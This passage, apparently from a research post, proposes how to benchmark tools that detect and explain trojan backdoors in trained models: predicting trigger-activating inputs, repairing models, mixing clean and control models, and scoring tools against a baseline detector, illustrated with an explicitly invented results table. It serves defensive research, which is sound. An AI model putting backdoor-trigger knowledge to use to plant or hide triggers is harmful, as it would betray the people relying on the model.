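- Which of these new inputs will activate the trojan?

Entrants would answer the last question without running the model on those inputs. A person could use a description such as "photographs with a fork", and a program could compare the inputs with its reconstructed trigger. The organisers could also ask both sides to repair the model, then test the repairs with the attacker's real trigger, which neither side has seen.

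Most models should be clean, as they would be in practice, and some should have natural triggers. Others should be controls that saw the trigger in training but learned to respond normally. Without these models, a tool could score well by finding something suspicious in every model.

Finally, the test should measure a tool's value as the improvement over the best method that doesn't explain anything. In this invented example, the detector and the tool each take an hour to run:

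| Method | Time | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 hour | 70% |
| Interpretability tool | 1 hour | 55% |
| Detector with extra time | 2 hours | 75% |
| Detector and interpretability tool | 2 hours | 78% |

On its own, the interpretability tool scores 15 percentage points lower than the detector, and a leaderboard would rank it last. Adding it to the detector raises the score by 8 points, but the detector could have gained 5 of those by running for another hour, so the tool contributes only 3.
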